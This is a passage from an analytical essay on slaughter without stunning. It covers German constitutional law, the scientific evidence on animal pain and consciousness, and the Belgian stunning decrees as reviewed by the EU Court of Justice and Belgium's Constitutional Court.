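Verniers holds that Article 20a had an indirect effect on freedom of religion, but no direct one. She notes that authorities kept refusing permits after 2006 and that courts overruled them, citing four such decisions from Bavaria and Stuttgart between December 2006 and July 2011. In her view, judges, unlike officials, did not take the new clause seriously.

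Her evidence supports a weaker claim. Authorities had already been refusing permits to Muslims before the amendment, since 1995, because of the Federal Administrative Court's first ruling. Their later refusals may have resulted as much from this existing practice, or from local opposition, as from the clause. PRI reported in 2013 that German authorities had become less tolerant of Muslim slaughter, although kosher slaughter was allowed. The clause protects a sheep equally regardless of who slaughters it, so it cannot explain this difference.

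The view that the amendment raised the burden on applicants has slightly more support. In Kassel it did so openly for two years. Some commentators still maintain that officials may grant a permit only if they can establish objectively that the religious rule is mandatory, and that a person who used to stun his animals cannot later claim a conviction against it. Lower Saxony's November 2010 decree on permits listed Article 20a among its legal bases. But the requirements that burden applicants most, such as proof of need, skill and suitable equipment, come from the 1986 statute and the materials behind it, and the Constitutional Court had approved them before the amendment added animal protection to the Basic Law. A butcher applying today would probably have to supply most of the same information without the amendment.

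For a butcher, the delay can be a heavier burden than the application form. If his application fails, he has to go to court and may lose his customers before he wins. The butcher in Hesse waited more than eleven years between his last permit and the 2006 ruling, and for nearly seven of those years Article 20a did not yet mention animals.

The amendment did strengthen the state's legal position in one respect, by supplying the constitutional value that most scholars thought the state needed to subject religious slaughter to permits. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, some authors see this as the amendment's whole effect, since it justified after the fact the compromise that the Constitutional Court had already found. A believer who wants to slaughter without any permit has lost his best constitutional argument, but little changes for one who applies for a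 permit.

Verniers also cites Evans, who attributes the clause's weakness in this field to the memory of the Holocaust. On this view, Germans find it hard to weigh animals' interests against those of a religious minority, and a similar clause might achieve more in a country without that past. Evans's theory may well explain why parliament has left the exemption alone, since abolishing it would again forbid Jews to slaughter by their rites. It explains the court rulings less well. In 1995 federal judges were prepared to exclude Muslims from the exemption altogether, and in 2006 they reached a different result because of a statute's wording and purpose.

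Some politicians tried to use the new constitutional position. In July 2007 the Bundesrat adopted a bill, proposed by Hesse, that would have made applicants prove both that mandatory religious rules required the slaughter and that it caused the animal no considerable additional pain compared with slaughter after stunning. In 2002 the Constitutional Court had left the question of pain open, and the exemption survived. Under the bill, an applicant would have lost whenever that question remained open. Few could have met the second condition, but the bill did not become law.

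It remains uncertain how far parliament could restrict religious slaughter. The Kassel judges thought it was free to keep or abolish the exemption. The Federal Administrative Court warned that an interpretation that eliminated the protection of religious freedom would give animals a precedence the constitution does not intend, and the same objection could be raised against a statute with that effect. The Constitutional Court held in January 2002 that a ban without exemptions would be unreasonable, but it weighed the butcher's rights against animal protection before animal protection had constitutional rank.

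## The evidence on pain when animals are slaughtered without stunning

In 2002 the Constitutional Court treated the science of stunning as unsettled, whereas the Court of Justice of the European Union later relied on a scientific consensus in favour of stunning. Most scientists who study slaughter agree that cutting the throat of a conscious animal hurts it. They disagree about how long cattle remain conscious afterwards, and some doubt that a very sharp knife causes much pain. The latest reviews date from 2025 and 2026, but the brain recordings they rate as most reliable are more than thirty years old.

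An animal slaughtered without stunning may feel fear or pain during restraint, pain from the cut, and further suffering until it loses consciousness. Researchers have to measure each of these separately. Nerve signals from a wound reach the brain within milliseconds, so an animal that loses consciousness after five seconds can still have felt the cut. Even if the cut were painless, a cow that stayed standing for another minute with its throat open could still suffer.

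### The Hanover experiments

The 1978 overview that the Constitutional Court cited goes back to a study that the federal agriculture ministry commissioned in 1974, while it was preparing new rules on slaughter. The ministry asked vets at the veterinary university in Hanover to measure pain and consciousness in sheep and calves. *Experiments for the objectification of pain and consciousness* (Schulze, Schultze-Petzold and colleagues, 1978) reports that the vets implanted electrodes in each animal's frontal bone to record an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity. They cut the throats of 17 sheep and 10 calves without stunning, and shot 6 sheep and 5 calves with a captive bolt before bleeding them.

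Right after the cut, the EEG looked the same as before. The vets thought it highly probable that all the animals stopped reacting within ten seconds. The trace was flat after at most 14 seconds in the sheep and 23 seconds in seven of the calves. No animal clearly reacted to the cut, and heat applied to some of the sheep afterwards did not increase their brain activity. The captive bolt worked on the calves but less well on the sheep. Heat increased the brain activity of one stunned sheep, and waves could still be recorded from one animal after 200 seconds. The vets concluded that a properly performed cut is painless for sheep and calves, and that the bolt device was suspect.

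The timings that Schulze and colleagues reported are better evidence than their conclusion about pain. An unchanged EEG suggests that the animal is still awake, but the vets had no tested way of reading pain from it. Even the ten-second figure is doubtful for calves. *Welfare of cattle at slaughter* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020), an opinion from the EU's European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), notes that the original data show an unchanged EEG for up to 18 seconds. One calf bled so poorly that the vets had to cut it again, and its EEG hardly changed for 24 seconds. Schulze and colleagues called their results a first contribution and wanted tests on a representative number of adult cattle.

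### Whether the cut hurts

Defenders of slaughter without stunning often point out that animals react calmly to the cut. The American animal scientists Temple Grandin and Joe Regenstein watched more than 3,000 cattle and calves in upright restraint and saw little more than a slight flinch when the blade touched the throat. The cardiologist Stuart Rosen, who defends shechita, compares the cut to those that surgeons accidentally give themselves while operating and notice only later.

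Nielsen and colleagues reply that an animal whose head is clamped cannot pull away, and that one with a severed windpipe cannot cry out. They also cite research on injured people, in which 72% of those with deep injuries such as fractures and stab wounds felt pain at once, while 53% of those with only skin injuries had a pain-free period first. A cut throat resembles the deep injuries, whereas Rosen's surgeons had only skin injuries.

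Researchers at Massey University in New Zealand used EEG to look for signs of pain in calves' brains. *A scientific comment on the welfare of domesticated ruminants slaughtered without stunning* (Johnson, Mellor and colleagues, 2015) explains the method. The researchers anaesthetise a calf just deeply enough that it feels nothing, so its cortex still responds to injury much as it would in a conscious animal. They first tested the method on calves whose horns they amputated. When they later cut the throats of 14 calves, the EEG changed in the way they expected after a painful injury.

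The change in brain activity might have come from the brain losing its blood supply rather than from the cut tissue, so Stafford, Mellor and colleagues (2009) tested the two causes separately in *Components of electroencephalographic responses to slaughter in halothane-anaesthetised calves*. In ten calves, they led the blood around the wound through tubes and then cut the neck. In seven others, they cut the major blood vessels and left most of the neck intact. The two groups responded differently, and the researchers attribute the response to ordinary slaughter mainly to the cut tissue. In a further experiment, they fired a captive bolt five seconds after the cut, which stopped the response from developing further in most calves.

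The main objection to the New Zealand experiment concerns the knife. According to Meat+Poultry's *Getting religious with slaughter*, the team used a machine-sharpened blade of 24.5 centimetres on calves of about 110 to 170 kilograms. A kosher slaughterman uses a much longer knife, sharpens it on a whetstone and holds the wound open. In *Discussion of research that shows that Kosher or Halal Slaughter without stunning*, Grandin therefore calls for EEG tests with a kosher knife in trained hands. Such tests would be worthwhile, but until someone runs them, the objection shows only that the kosher cut might hurt less. The objection is weaker for halal slaughter, because many halal butchers use knives like the one in the experiment.

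A French team has since studied conscious cows (Terlouw, Paulmier and colleagues 2025, *Slaughter of cattle without stunning*). They injected the neck with a local anaesthetic in one group and salt water in the other, then cut it an hour later with a 35-centimetre knife. Heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol rose in both groups. The cows without anaesthetic took longer to stop breathing after losing the reflex that closes the eye, and their meat became acidic faster, which the researchers attributed to greater stress, probably from pain. This evidence is weak because the difference in breathing appears only if two of the 15 cows are left out, and several other indicators did not differ. The study is more useful as evidence against the idea that the body numbs itself, because endorphins, the body's own painkillers, did not rise after the cut in either group.

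EFSA's experts concluded that slaughter without stunning causes severe pain, fear and distress in a significant proportion of animals. They acknowledged that some animals may feel little pain, since 30 to 40% of people in emergencies feel none at first. According to *EFSA reiterates that slaughter without stunning should not be practiced* (2020), a summary by the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals, the agency had taken this position before.

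### How long the animal stays conscious

Researchers usually judge that an animal has lost consciousness when large, slow waves take over its EEG, as they do in unconscious people. A flat EEG comes later, so it gives only an upper limit on the time to unconsciousness. Other researchers record when the animal collapses. The table combines figures from *Welfare of sheep and goats at slaughter* (an EFSA opinion by Nielsen and colleagues) and *Electrophysiologic evidence of loss of consciousness in cattle during slaughter* (Haut, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026).

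| Animals | Sign | Seconds after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 calves | Slow waves, electrodes inside the skull | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 8 cows | Slow waves, electrodes inside the skull | 5 to 13, average 7.5 |
| 14 anaesthetised calves | Slow waves, electrodes outside the skull | Average 76 |
| 25 calves, turned over | Slow waves, electrodes outside the skull | Average 49 |
| 7 calves, upright | Slow waves, electrodes outside the skull | Average 109 |
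| 174 adult cattle | Collapse | Average about 20, longest 265 |
| Sheep | Change in EEG | Average 15 |
| 8 lambs, heads not held | Change in brain activity | 22 to 82, average 52 |

Haut and colleagues, most of them human neurologists, reviewed nine studies of cattle and trust electrodes inside the skull more than those outside it. Electrodes outside the skull also pick up muscle movement, which in one study obscured the trace for 5 to 20 seconds after the cut. Other researchers compared the two kinds of recording in calves and found that the signal from outside the skull faded more slowly. In the study with averages of 49 and 109 seconds, some calves had lost even their brainstem reflexes before the EEG classed them as unconscious. These findings are good reasons to distrust the long averages.

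The brain recordings are weaker evidence that every animal is unconscious within 13 seconds. They come from 23 animals in four studies published between 1963 and 1992, and only eight of the animals were full-grown cows. The study of 174 cattle falls outside the review because it recorded only behaviour. Slaughtermen released each animal's head after the cut, and the researchers watched the animal fall. Half had collapsed within 11 seconds, but 14% stood up again, and 8% took a minute or more to collapse for the last time. The position of an electrode cannot explain why an animal gets up. If 8% of cattle take that long, a random group of eight will include none of them about half the time, so the recordings could easily have missed them.

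One explanation for why some cattle stand up after the cut is that the severed end of a carotid artery can retract and seal itself in swollen tissue, forming a false aneurysm. In cattle, unlike sheep, the vertebral arteries at the back of the neck, which the knife does not reach, also feed the network of vessels that supplies the brain. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of calves in which flow through these arteries stayed at about 30% for up to three minutes when a carotid closed. Hascalovici, Pozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Vertebral Artery Contribution to Cerebral Cortex Perfusion in Cattle After Slaughter*, reviewed 13 studies and found the remaining flow negligible and mostly diverted away from the cortex. If they are right, this flow does not explain why some cattle stood up.

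The most alarming figures also need caution. EFSA's experts mention that consciousness can return more than five minutes after the cut, but this figure is based on signs of "possible" sensibility in week-old calves. In *Physiologic reactions during the slaughter of cattle and sheep*, Kallweit, Ellendorf and colleagues (1989) found that the brains of cattle still responded to visual stimuli for 55 seconds on average after the ritual cut, and to stimulation of the body for 77 seconds, whereas a captive bolt ended both responses immediately. They were right to draw no conclusion about pain because, as Haut and colleagues point out, such responses commonly persist in patients under deep anaesthesia.

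The researchers on each side have also reviewed their own work. Johnson and Mellor took part in the New Zealand experiments that their review relies on. Haut and colleagues cite an earlier review that Haut co-wrote and that reached similar conclusions, Hascalovici, Schipper and colleagues (2025), *Rapid loss of consciousness in cattle following nonstun slaughter*. That review rated four of 15 studies as high quality and found that cattle lose consciousness within ten seconds if the slaughter is done correctly, in ideal conditions and with little stress. In September 2025 Johnson and colleagues corrected a figure in their 2015 review, giving 19 to 113 seconds as the time until the EEG of cattle falls below a set strength. In November the same journal printed a letter about the review from Hascalovici and a reply from Johnson. Haut and colleagues expect today's stricter research ethics to prevent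 large studies that record from inside the skull, so new recordings of this kind may not settle the matter soon.

The range is narrower for sheep, at 2 to 20 seconds according to Johnson and colleagues. The eight lambs in the table took longer, probably because nobody held up their heads, which sank onto the wound and slowed the bleeding. The cut also matters. According to *Pros and cons of different stunning methods from a Halal perspective*, sheep lose consciousness after 14 seconds if the slaughterman severs both carotid arteries and both jugular veins, but after 70 seconds if he severs only one of each.

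### Holding the animal still

To slaughter cattle without stunning, slaughtermen must hold the animal from all sides and stretch its neck. Nielsen and colleagues report that 78% of cattle slaughtered this way in Europe go into a device that turns them, sometimes onto their backs. In one study, cattle turned on their side struggled for 31 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds for cattle held upright. But an upright animal may lean its wound against the front of the box and bleed more slowly, which could explain the 109 seconds in the table. Grandin adds that 36 to 69% of cattle cut upright inhaled blood.

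An EU-funded study of 1,113 cattle in 18 slaughterhouses found no significant difference in welfare between restraint positions. EFSA's experts think the design of the device and the way workers use it matter more. A stunning rule does not prevent all the distress of restraint, because slaughtermen also confine cattle in a box to stun them, and electrical stunning requires them to clamp the head. The rule prevents only the additional distress of restraint for slaughter without stunning, which none of these studies measures.

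### When stunning fails

Stunning prevents an animal from feeling the cut only if it works. *Indicators used in livestock to assess unconsciousness after stunning*, a review, cites a study of more than 37,000 pigs and cattle in which 3 to 14% showed signs of insufficient stunning. The rate depended on the method and varied widely between slaughterhouses. In a smaller study, 8% of 67 electrically stunned cattle showed signs of consciousness 20 and 90 seconds later.

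Reversible stunning can also wear off too soon. According to Nielsen and colleagues, adult cattle recover from head-only stunning after 45 to 90 seconds. But in calves whose carotid arteries closed after a neck cut, brain activity lasted up to 127 seconds. After a chest cut, which severs the trunk that feeds those arteries, brain activity ceased within 60 seconds. When the current stopped the heart, cattle developed no false aneurysms, but believers who require a beating heart cannot accept that method.

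A fair comparison must include the failure rate of stunning, because a badly stunned animal may feel both the failed stun and the cut. At the worst average rate, 14 in 100 animals would show signs of consciousness after stunning, whereas without stunning all 100 are conscious when they are cut. Slaughtermen can also stun an animal again if they notice the failure. The failure rate is therefore a strong reason to inspect slaughterhouses but only a weak argument against stunning. It also shows that comparing perfect stunning with a badly performed ritual cut is unfair.

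### Blood loss after stunning

Researchers have also tested the concern that stunning impedes bleeding. Nielsen and colleagues cite a comparison of cattle stunned with a captive bolt and unstunned cattle, which measured blood loss as a percentage of what each animal lost in the first two minutes. Stunned cattle lost 25% in 10.6 seconds and 50% in 35.8 seconds, compared with 17.3 and 37.5 seconds for unstunned cattle. Both groups had lost 90% after 94 seconds.

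These figures describe how fast the animals bled rather than how much blood they lost in total. The captive bolt also differs from the reversible electrical stunning that many halal certifiers accept. In a separate study of sheep, Anil and colleagues found no difference in blood loss between religious slaughter and slaughter with stunning.

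## Belgium's stunning requirement under EU law

Lawmakers in two of Belgium's three regions accepted EFSA's expert view that slaughter without stunning causes serious suffering, and ended the religious exemption from stunning. They could do so only if EU law allowed it, because the EU regulates slaughter under its common agricultural policy.

### What the regulation requires and allows

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1099/2009* (2009) has governed slaughter in the EU since 2013. Under Article 4(1), slaughtermen may kill an animal only after stunning it, and it must stay unconscious until it dies. If the stunning does not kill the animal, they must bleed it or otherwise ensure its death as quickly as possible. Article 4(4) exempts animals from stunning when they are slaughtered by methods that religious rites prescribe, provided the slaughter takes place in a slaughterhouse.

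Article 26 lets member states keep stricter rules that they already had and adopt new ones in three fields, one of which is religious slaughter under Article 4(4). They must notify the European Commission of these rules and may not use them to keep out meat from another member state with laxer ones.

The article does not specify how strict the new rules may be. A state can certainly require a vet to attend every religious slaughter, but it is less clear that a state can require stunning, because that would eliminate the exemption there.

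### Two earlier rulings

The Court of Justice had ruled on religious slaughter twice before the Flemish stunning rule reached it. The first case, C-426/16, concerned the Feast of Sacrifice, when many Muslim families have a sheep slaughtered within a few days. The approved slaughterhouses in the province of Antwerp could not meet the demand, so for years the Flemish authorities had allowed temporary sites. When the minister ended this practice because the sites did not meet EU standards, Muslim organisations sued. In May 2018 the Court held that the duty to use an approved slaughterhouse did not restrict freedom of religion. According to the case summary in Law and Pluralism, a university database, the Court regarded the duty as a way of organising slaughter (*Liga van Moskeeën en Islamitische Organisaties Provincie Antwerpen, VZW and Others*).

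Peters (2020), in *Religious Slaughter and Animal Welfare Revisited*, agrees with the result but thinks the Court should have considered the rights of religious minorities more broadly and said more about animal welfare. Hehemann, in *Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter*, warns against concluding that a neutral rule can never infringe freedom of religion. She is right, because a general duty to stun applies to every butcher but conflicts with the beliefs of only a few.

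Case C-497/17 began when OABA, a French animal welfare organisation, objected to the organic label on halal beef from unstunned cattle. EU rules on organic farming required producers to keep an animal's suffering to a minimum, including at slaughter. In February 2019 the Court held that an accurate cut with a sharp knife can limit the suffering but does not meet this standard, so the meat could not carry the label. Wattier (2022) points out in *Ritual Slaughter Case* that the Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, had seen no objection to the label.

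The ruling deprived believers only of a label, and butchers could still sell the meat as halal. But the judges had now held that stunning an animal before slaughter is better for it, a question they had not needed to decide in the Antwerp case.

### The Flemish and Walloon decrees

A Belgian federal law of 1986 required slaughtermen to stun vertebrates, but it exempted slaughter prescribed by a religious rite. Bills to abolish the exemption failed in the federal parliament from 1995 onwards. In 2006 the Conseil d'État, which advises Belgian parliaments on draft laws, found that abolishing the exemption would interfere disproportionately with freedom of religion. A reform of the state transferred responsibility for animal welfare to the regions in 2014. In the same year 10,000 people marched in Brussels for a ban, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *The Belgian Constitutional Court upholds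 the ban on slaughter without stunning*.

*Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights' later judgment on the same rules, sets out their parliamentary history. In June 2016 the Conseil d'État advised the Flemish Parliament to seek a balance through dialogue with the religious communities. The Flemish minister appointed an intermediary, who consulted Muslim and Jewish organisations, the meat industry and GAIA, Belgium's best-known animal rights organisation. He recommended compulsory reversible stunning for species where a suitable method exists, and stunning right after the cut for the others.

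Parliament wrote both proposals into its decree of 7 July 2017, adopted by 88 votes to none with one abstention. Since 1 January 2019, slaughtermen in Flanders have had to stun animals even for religious slaughter, using a reversible method that does not itself kill the animal. Anyone who breaks the rule risks up to five years in prison. Hunting, fishing and pest control remain exempt.

The decree is less strict for cattle than its main rule. Until the Flemish Government decides that reversible stunning is practicable for cattle, slaughterers may stun them immediately after the cut. The animal can therefore still be conscious when it is cut, although it suffers for a shorter time afterwards. This exception also matters to Jewish believers because some Orthodox authorities have accepted stunning after the cut, but it does not cover sheep.

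In Wallonia the Conseil d'État repeated in February 2017 that abolishing the exemption for religious slaughter would be disproportionate. The drafters of the Walloon decree disagreed, arguing that reversible stunning offered believers a proportionate alternative and that they could still buy imported meat. The Walloon Parliament approved the change by 66 votes to none, with three abstentions, and the rule is now in the region's animal welfare code of 4 October 2018. The drafters intended to let cattle be stunned after the cut, but only until the end of 2020.

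### Why Brussels kept the exemption

The Brussels-Capital Region has the largest Muslim population of Belgium's three regions. Wattier suspects that this is why it kept the exemption, since a ban could harm businesses, make parties lose votes and drive slaughter underground.

In 2022 the parties DéFI, Groen and Open VLD tabled a bill for compulsory stunning, and a committee of the Brussels parliament rejected it. On 17 June the full parliament voted 42 to 38, with eight abstentions, to follow the committee and scrap the bill, according to the news agency JTA. The Strasbourg judgment records the 42 as votes for the bill, which cannot be right, since the bill failed. According to The Brussels Times' *Ban on ritual slaughter rejected by Brussels Parliament*, the Socialists, the Workers' Party, the French-speaking Greens and the centrist Les Engagés wanted to scrap the bill. Most members of the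 liberal MR and the Flemish nationalist N-VA wanted to keep it.

Nothing had changed by the autumn of 2026. A draft animal welfare code that the former minister Bernard Clerfayt tabled in September 2023 was still waiting in committee, and Lhuillier (2026) reports in *Code du bien-être animal* that a vet had started a citizens' petition to revive it. On 7 October the MR refused to put an N-VA text on the committee's agenda, and the N-VA accused the MR of giving in to the Socialists (Joinau, 2026, *Code du bien-être animal à Bruxelles*).

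*GAIA protests against slaughter without stunning in Brussels* (Apelblat, 2026) reports GAIA's argument that the courts have ruled and that some members of parliament still refuse to debate the matter. But the courts have held only that a region may require stunning. No ruling obliges Brussels to do so, and the animal clause that Belgium added to its constitution in 2024 is too weak to force it.

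### The test in C-336/19

Jewish and Muslim organisations asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the decrees. On 4 April 2019 it referred three questions from the Flemish case to the Court of Justice:

1. Does Article 26 allow a member state to require reversible stunning in religious slaughter?
2. If so, is the article compatible with freedom of religion under Article 10 of the Charter?
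3. Does it discriminate against believers, given that the EU does not require stunning for hunting, fishing, or cultural and sporting events?

On 17 December 2020, the Grand Chamber, a formation of fifteen judges for important cases, held that the regulation allows member states to require stunning as long as they respect the Charter. It reasoned that the exemption is a derogation that exists solely to protect freedom of religion. The regulation does not itself reconcile that freedom with animal welfare, but sets a framework within which member states must do so. The judgment then examines whether the Flemish decree respects the Charter.

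The judges accepted that the decree limits freedom of religion, because reversible stunning appears incompatible with certain Jewish and Islamic precepts. They did not ask whether those precepts are correct. They had found no limitation in the Antwerp case, so this was the first slaughter case in which they had to decide whether a limitation was justified.

The Court held that the decree leaves the essence of the right intact, as the Charter requires, because it affects only one aspect of the ritual and does not prohibit ritual slaughter as such. This does not help a believer who thinks that stunning makes the meat forbidden. In *Religious slaughter, pre-stunning and the CJEU*, Frank Cranmer of Law & Religion UK found the judgment correct in law but thought that it completely missed the point of the challenge.

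If each believer could define the essence of freedom of religion, no state could regulate any practice that somebody considers indispensable. But a judge who says that stunning concerns only one aspect of the rite needs some basis for deciding which aspects matter. The Court could have avoided this difficulty by pointing out that believers may still eat imported meat from unstunned animals, an argument it used only later.

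**Aim and suitability.** The judges readily accepted that animal welfare is an objective of general interest, based on their own case law and Article 13 TFEU, and that stunning is an appropriate way to promote it.

In assessing necessity, the Court relied on the discretion of the member states. It adopted the European Court of Human Rights' view that national lawmakers deserve a wide margin when opinions on religion and the state reasonably differ. The EU legislature had also left the question to the states because they disagreed about it. The Court then cited a scientific consensus, based on the European Food Safety Authority's opinions, that prior stunning is the best way to reduce suffering at the time of killing.

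That consensus is enough for this step, even though scientists disagree about how long cattle stay conscious. The most plausible milder measure is stunning after the cut, which the decree accepts for cattle, but it protects the animal less well because the animal is conscious during the cut. The Flemish drafters had said that milder measures in general might reduce the harm somewhat but could not prevent it.

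**Balancing.** How much stunning helps matters a great deal at this step, but the Court made no estimate, just as the German Constitutional Court had made none in 2002. It gave other reasons for finding the decree proportionate:

- The Flemish Parliament had relied on research showing that stunning does not impair bleeding, and had chosen a method after which the animal still dies from loss of blood.
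- The Charter is a "living instrument", which judges have to interpret in the light of present-day conditions. Democratic societies attach more and more importance to animal welfare, so it may now count for more against religious slaughter.
- The decree does not stop anyone from importing meat from unstunned animals, whether from other member states, most of which allow such slaughter, or from outside the EU.

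The point about bleeding does not answer the Jewish objection that stunning injures the animal, but the Court did not distinguish between Judaism and Islam.

### Why hunting and bullfights did not help the applicants

The third question was based on the applicants' argument that the EU treats believers worse than hunters, anglers and the organisers of cultural events at which animals die, since the regulation lets states require believers to stun animals but contains no similar rule for the others. A similar argument had succeeded in Germany in 2002, when the Constitutional Court found it one-sided to make exceptions for hunters but none for believers.

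The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020), summarises why the Court rejected the comparison. Cultural and sporting events yield too little meat to be reasonably regarded as food production, which is what the regulation covers. Hunting and fishing would be meaningless if the animals had to be stunned first. Fish farms do produce food, but the Court accepted that the EU legislature still lacked sufficient scientific opinions and economic studies to regulate them.

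The Court's reasoning on hunting is sound, though limited. Its reasoning on cultural events is weaker, because a bull in an arena does not suffer less if its meat has no economic importance. It explains why a regulation on food production does not cover such events, but not why the EU legislature found it more urgent to deal with the slaughter of sheep for a religious meal. Hehemann finds that the Court failed to examine this question in depth, and Wattier also thinks it could have given fuller reasons.

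The German case also differed in that the judges considered hunting as part of the balancing, whereas the question in Luxembourg was one of discrimination, which requires comparable situations. The applicants would have done better to argue that the hunting exemption in the Flemish decree shows how little weight Flanders gives to unstunned death when Flemish traditions are involved. That argument would have been about balancing, on which the Court said much less.

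### Where the Advocate General and the Court parted

Advocate General Gerard Hogan had advised the Court on 10 September 2020 to decide the case the other way. He proposed that member states could adopt stricter rules than those in the regulation but had to respect its exemption for religious rites, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België* (2020).

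| Question | Hogan | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reconciled animal welfare with freedom of religion? | The EU legislature, when it adopted the exemption | Each member state, within the regulation's framework |
| What may stricter national rules do? | Regulate slaughter without stunning, for example by requiring a vet or trained slaughtermen | Also require reversible stunning |
| What is essential to the rite? | The absence of stunning, because many believers regard it as essential | The act of slaughter, of which the decree affects one aspect |

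Hogan did not dispute that stunning is better for animals, and he admitted that religious slaughter "often sits uneasily with modern conceptions of animal welfare". But he saw the exemption as a political choice that the EU legislature was entitled to make, and he thought that a state that requires stunning in every case leaves the exemption without effect. JUSTICE, a Jewish lawyers' journal, quotes him as saying that stricter rules may not lead to the "elimination or quasi elimination" of ritual slaughter and must leave the core of the practice intact. He also said that a secular court cannot choose between rival views of religious orthodoxy.

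Hogan and the Court therefore disagreed mainly about how to interpret Article 26(2)(c). Hogan did not find that the burden of a duty to stun would always outweigh its benefit to animals under the Charter, or that Article 26 was invalid. On his reading, the EU could still have abolished the exemption by amending the regulation, and only then would the Court have had to decide whether the Charter allows it.

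The text of the regulation gives some support to both Hogan's reading and the Court's. Article 26(2)(c) covers slaughter "in accordance with Article 4(4)", which is by definition exempt from the duty to stun, and a power to regulate a practice usually presupposes that the practice continues. But the article allows more extensive protection and sets no upper limit. It also lets states keep older rules, and Sweden had required stunning in all slaughter long before 2009. If Hogan were right, Flemish believers would have a claim to the exemption and Swedish believers would not, simply because Sweden acted earlier. Hehemann sides with the Court on this point.

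The Court's reading is slightly better, but it gives believers less certain protection than Hogan's fixed rule would have. The Court left their protection to a proportionality review, which it then conducted leniently.

### What scholars made of the judgment

Nakanishi (2021), in *Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België*, sees a "definite preference" for animal welfare over freedom of religion, and Wattier finds the same tendency in the ruling on the organic label. This fits the outcomes well enough, but in the Flemish case the Flemish Parliament chose to put animal welfare first, and the Court allowed it. Member states that keep the exemption for religious slaughter also comply with EU law.

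Hehemann's main doubt concerns imports. The Court named only nine member states that require stunning before or after the cut, so believers in Flanders could buy their meat elsewhere. If more states require stunning, the supply will shrink, and meat from outside the EU may cost more because of customs duties. The Court did not say whether a ban would still be proportionate once most member states had one. In 2019, Poland, a major exporter of halal and kosher meat, had proposed restricting its exports.

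In October 2026, the Dutch Party for Animals sent parliament a renewed bill to ban all slaughter without stunning (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Animal rights party renews bill to ban cruel slaughter methods*). A month later OABA, the claimant in the organic label case, announced in *Abattage sans étourdissement* (2026) that it was suing 60 French prefects who had refused to withdraw or suspend slaughterhouses' permits. Neither step has yet cut off a source of meat from unstunned animals. If enough such steps did, a Belgian court would have good reason to refer the question to the Court of Justice again.

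Imports also weaken the animal welfare case for the decree. If a believer in Antwerp buys French lamb instead of Flemish lamb, the number of sheep that die conscious does not fall. The decree therefore benefits only the animals whose meat is not replaced by imports, apart from any effect of the example Flanders sets. The Court counted believers' access to imports in the decree's favour but did not mention that those imports reduce its benefit to animals.

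Hehemann also distrusts the argument about a changing society, because parties hostile to Muslims or Jews could use it to restrict Muslim or Jewish practices under the guise of concern for animals. The argument is also a problem in principle. Fundamental rights are supposed to protect minorities from the majority's views, so a right that shrinks as those views change gives less protection when a minority needs it most. The Court could reply that the importance of any public interest depends partly on what society thinks of it, and that judges who ignored this would be left applying the values of the past. That is a fair reply as far as the aim of animal welfare is concerned, but a court that relies on it should look harder at the burden on believers, and the judgment contains little about that burden beyond the remark about imports.

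*The troubling case of non stun slaughter* (2020), from the animal lawyers' group A-LAW, criticises Hogan's opinion as an example of a tendency to set animal interests against human ones, although protecting animals often serves people too. That may be true of factory farming, but in this case the believers' interests do conflict with the sheep's.

### How the Belgian Constitutional Court used the answer

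On 30 September 2021 the Constitutional Court dismissed the actions against the Flemish decree (judgment 117/2021) and the Walloon decree (judgment 118/2021). The EU Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law bound it. It could still have found a violation of the Belgian constitution alone, but it treats constitutional rights and the matching rights in international treaties as an inseparable whole. Wattier therefore considered the result predictable.

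The Constitutional Court largely followed the reasoning of the Court of Justice but added a point about the requirement's aim. Since the European Convention on Human Rights does not list animal welfare among the grounds for limiting freedom of religion, the Constitutional Court linked it to two grounds that the Convention does list. It held that preventing avoidable animal suffering protects morals, because many people in Flanders regard animal protection as a moral value, and that it also protects the rights and freedoms of people for whom animal welfare is part of their conception of life.

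The link between animal protection and the rights of others is hard to follow, because nobody loses the freedom to care about animals when a neighbour eats lamb from an unstunned sheep. The link to public morals is more convincing, but it makes the sheep's protection depend on human opinion, whereas Article 13 TFEU refers to animals' own ability to feel.

Belgium's Constitutional Court also considered the objection that reversible stunning does not help believers who reject it. It replied that it could not assess what the religions require, but that allowing reversible stunning could still count in favour of proportionality. The German Constitutional Court had taken the opposite approach in 2002, when it held that an exemption Muslims could not use would be unconstitutional. Offering reversible stunning shows that parliament tried to accommodate believers, but it does not reduce the burden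 on those who cannot accept it.

A related complaint was that the decrees breach the separation of church and state. Some scholars argue that a state violates its duty of neutrality when it presents reversible stunning as compatible with a rite, because it is then judging religious doctrine. The Constitutional Court answered that the decrees only make this method available and do not define how a rite should proceed. That is true of their wording, but the Flemish explanatory memorandum also claimed that the method respects "the spirit of ritual slaughter", which is a question for rabbis and imams.

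Other critics hold that freedom of religion should outweigh animal welfare because animals have no rights, so there is no conflict between two rights. Wattier replies that the freedom to practise a religion is not absolute and that parliament may restrict it if the usual conditions are met. Her answer is enough under the Charter, which allows limits for objectives of general interest as well as for the rights of others. She also suggests that the conflict might become one between rights as the law increasingly recognises animals as sentient, though Belgian law has not given animals rights.

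The judges quickly rejected the remaining complaints. Butchers argued that the decrees prevented them from carrying on their trade and favoured slaughterhouses in Brussels. The judges replied that freedom of enterprise is not absolute and referred to their reasoning on religion. They also saw no discrimination in treating Jews and Muslims alike, since at least part of each community objects to stunning, and they adopted the EU Court of Justice's answer on hunting and fishing.

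The Constitutional Court, however, departed from the Court of Justice on imports. It noted that EU law prevents Flanders from banning meat from animals slaughtered without stunning in other member states, and held that a legislature which cannot protect animals fully may still protect them as far as its powers allow. But it also held that the rules in other countries and regions are irrelevant to whether the decree is proportionate, whereas the Court of Justice had counted the availability of such meat from elsewhere in the decree's favour. On the Constitutional Court's reasoning, the decree would remain constitutional even if no other country allowed slaughter without stunning.

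## Belgium's stunning requirement before the European Court of Human Rights

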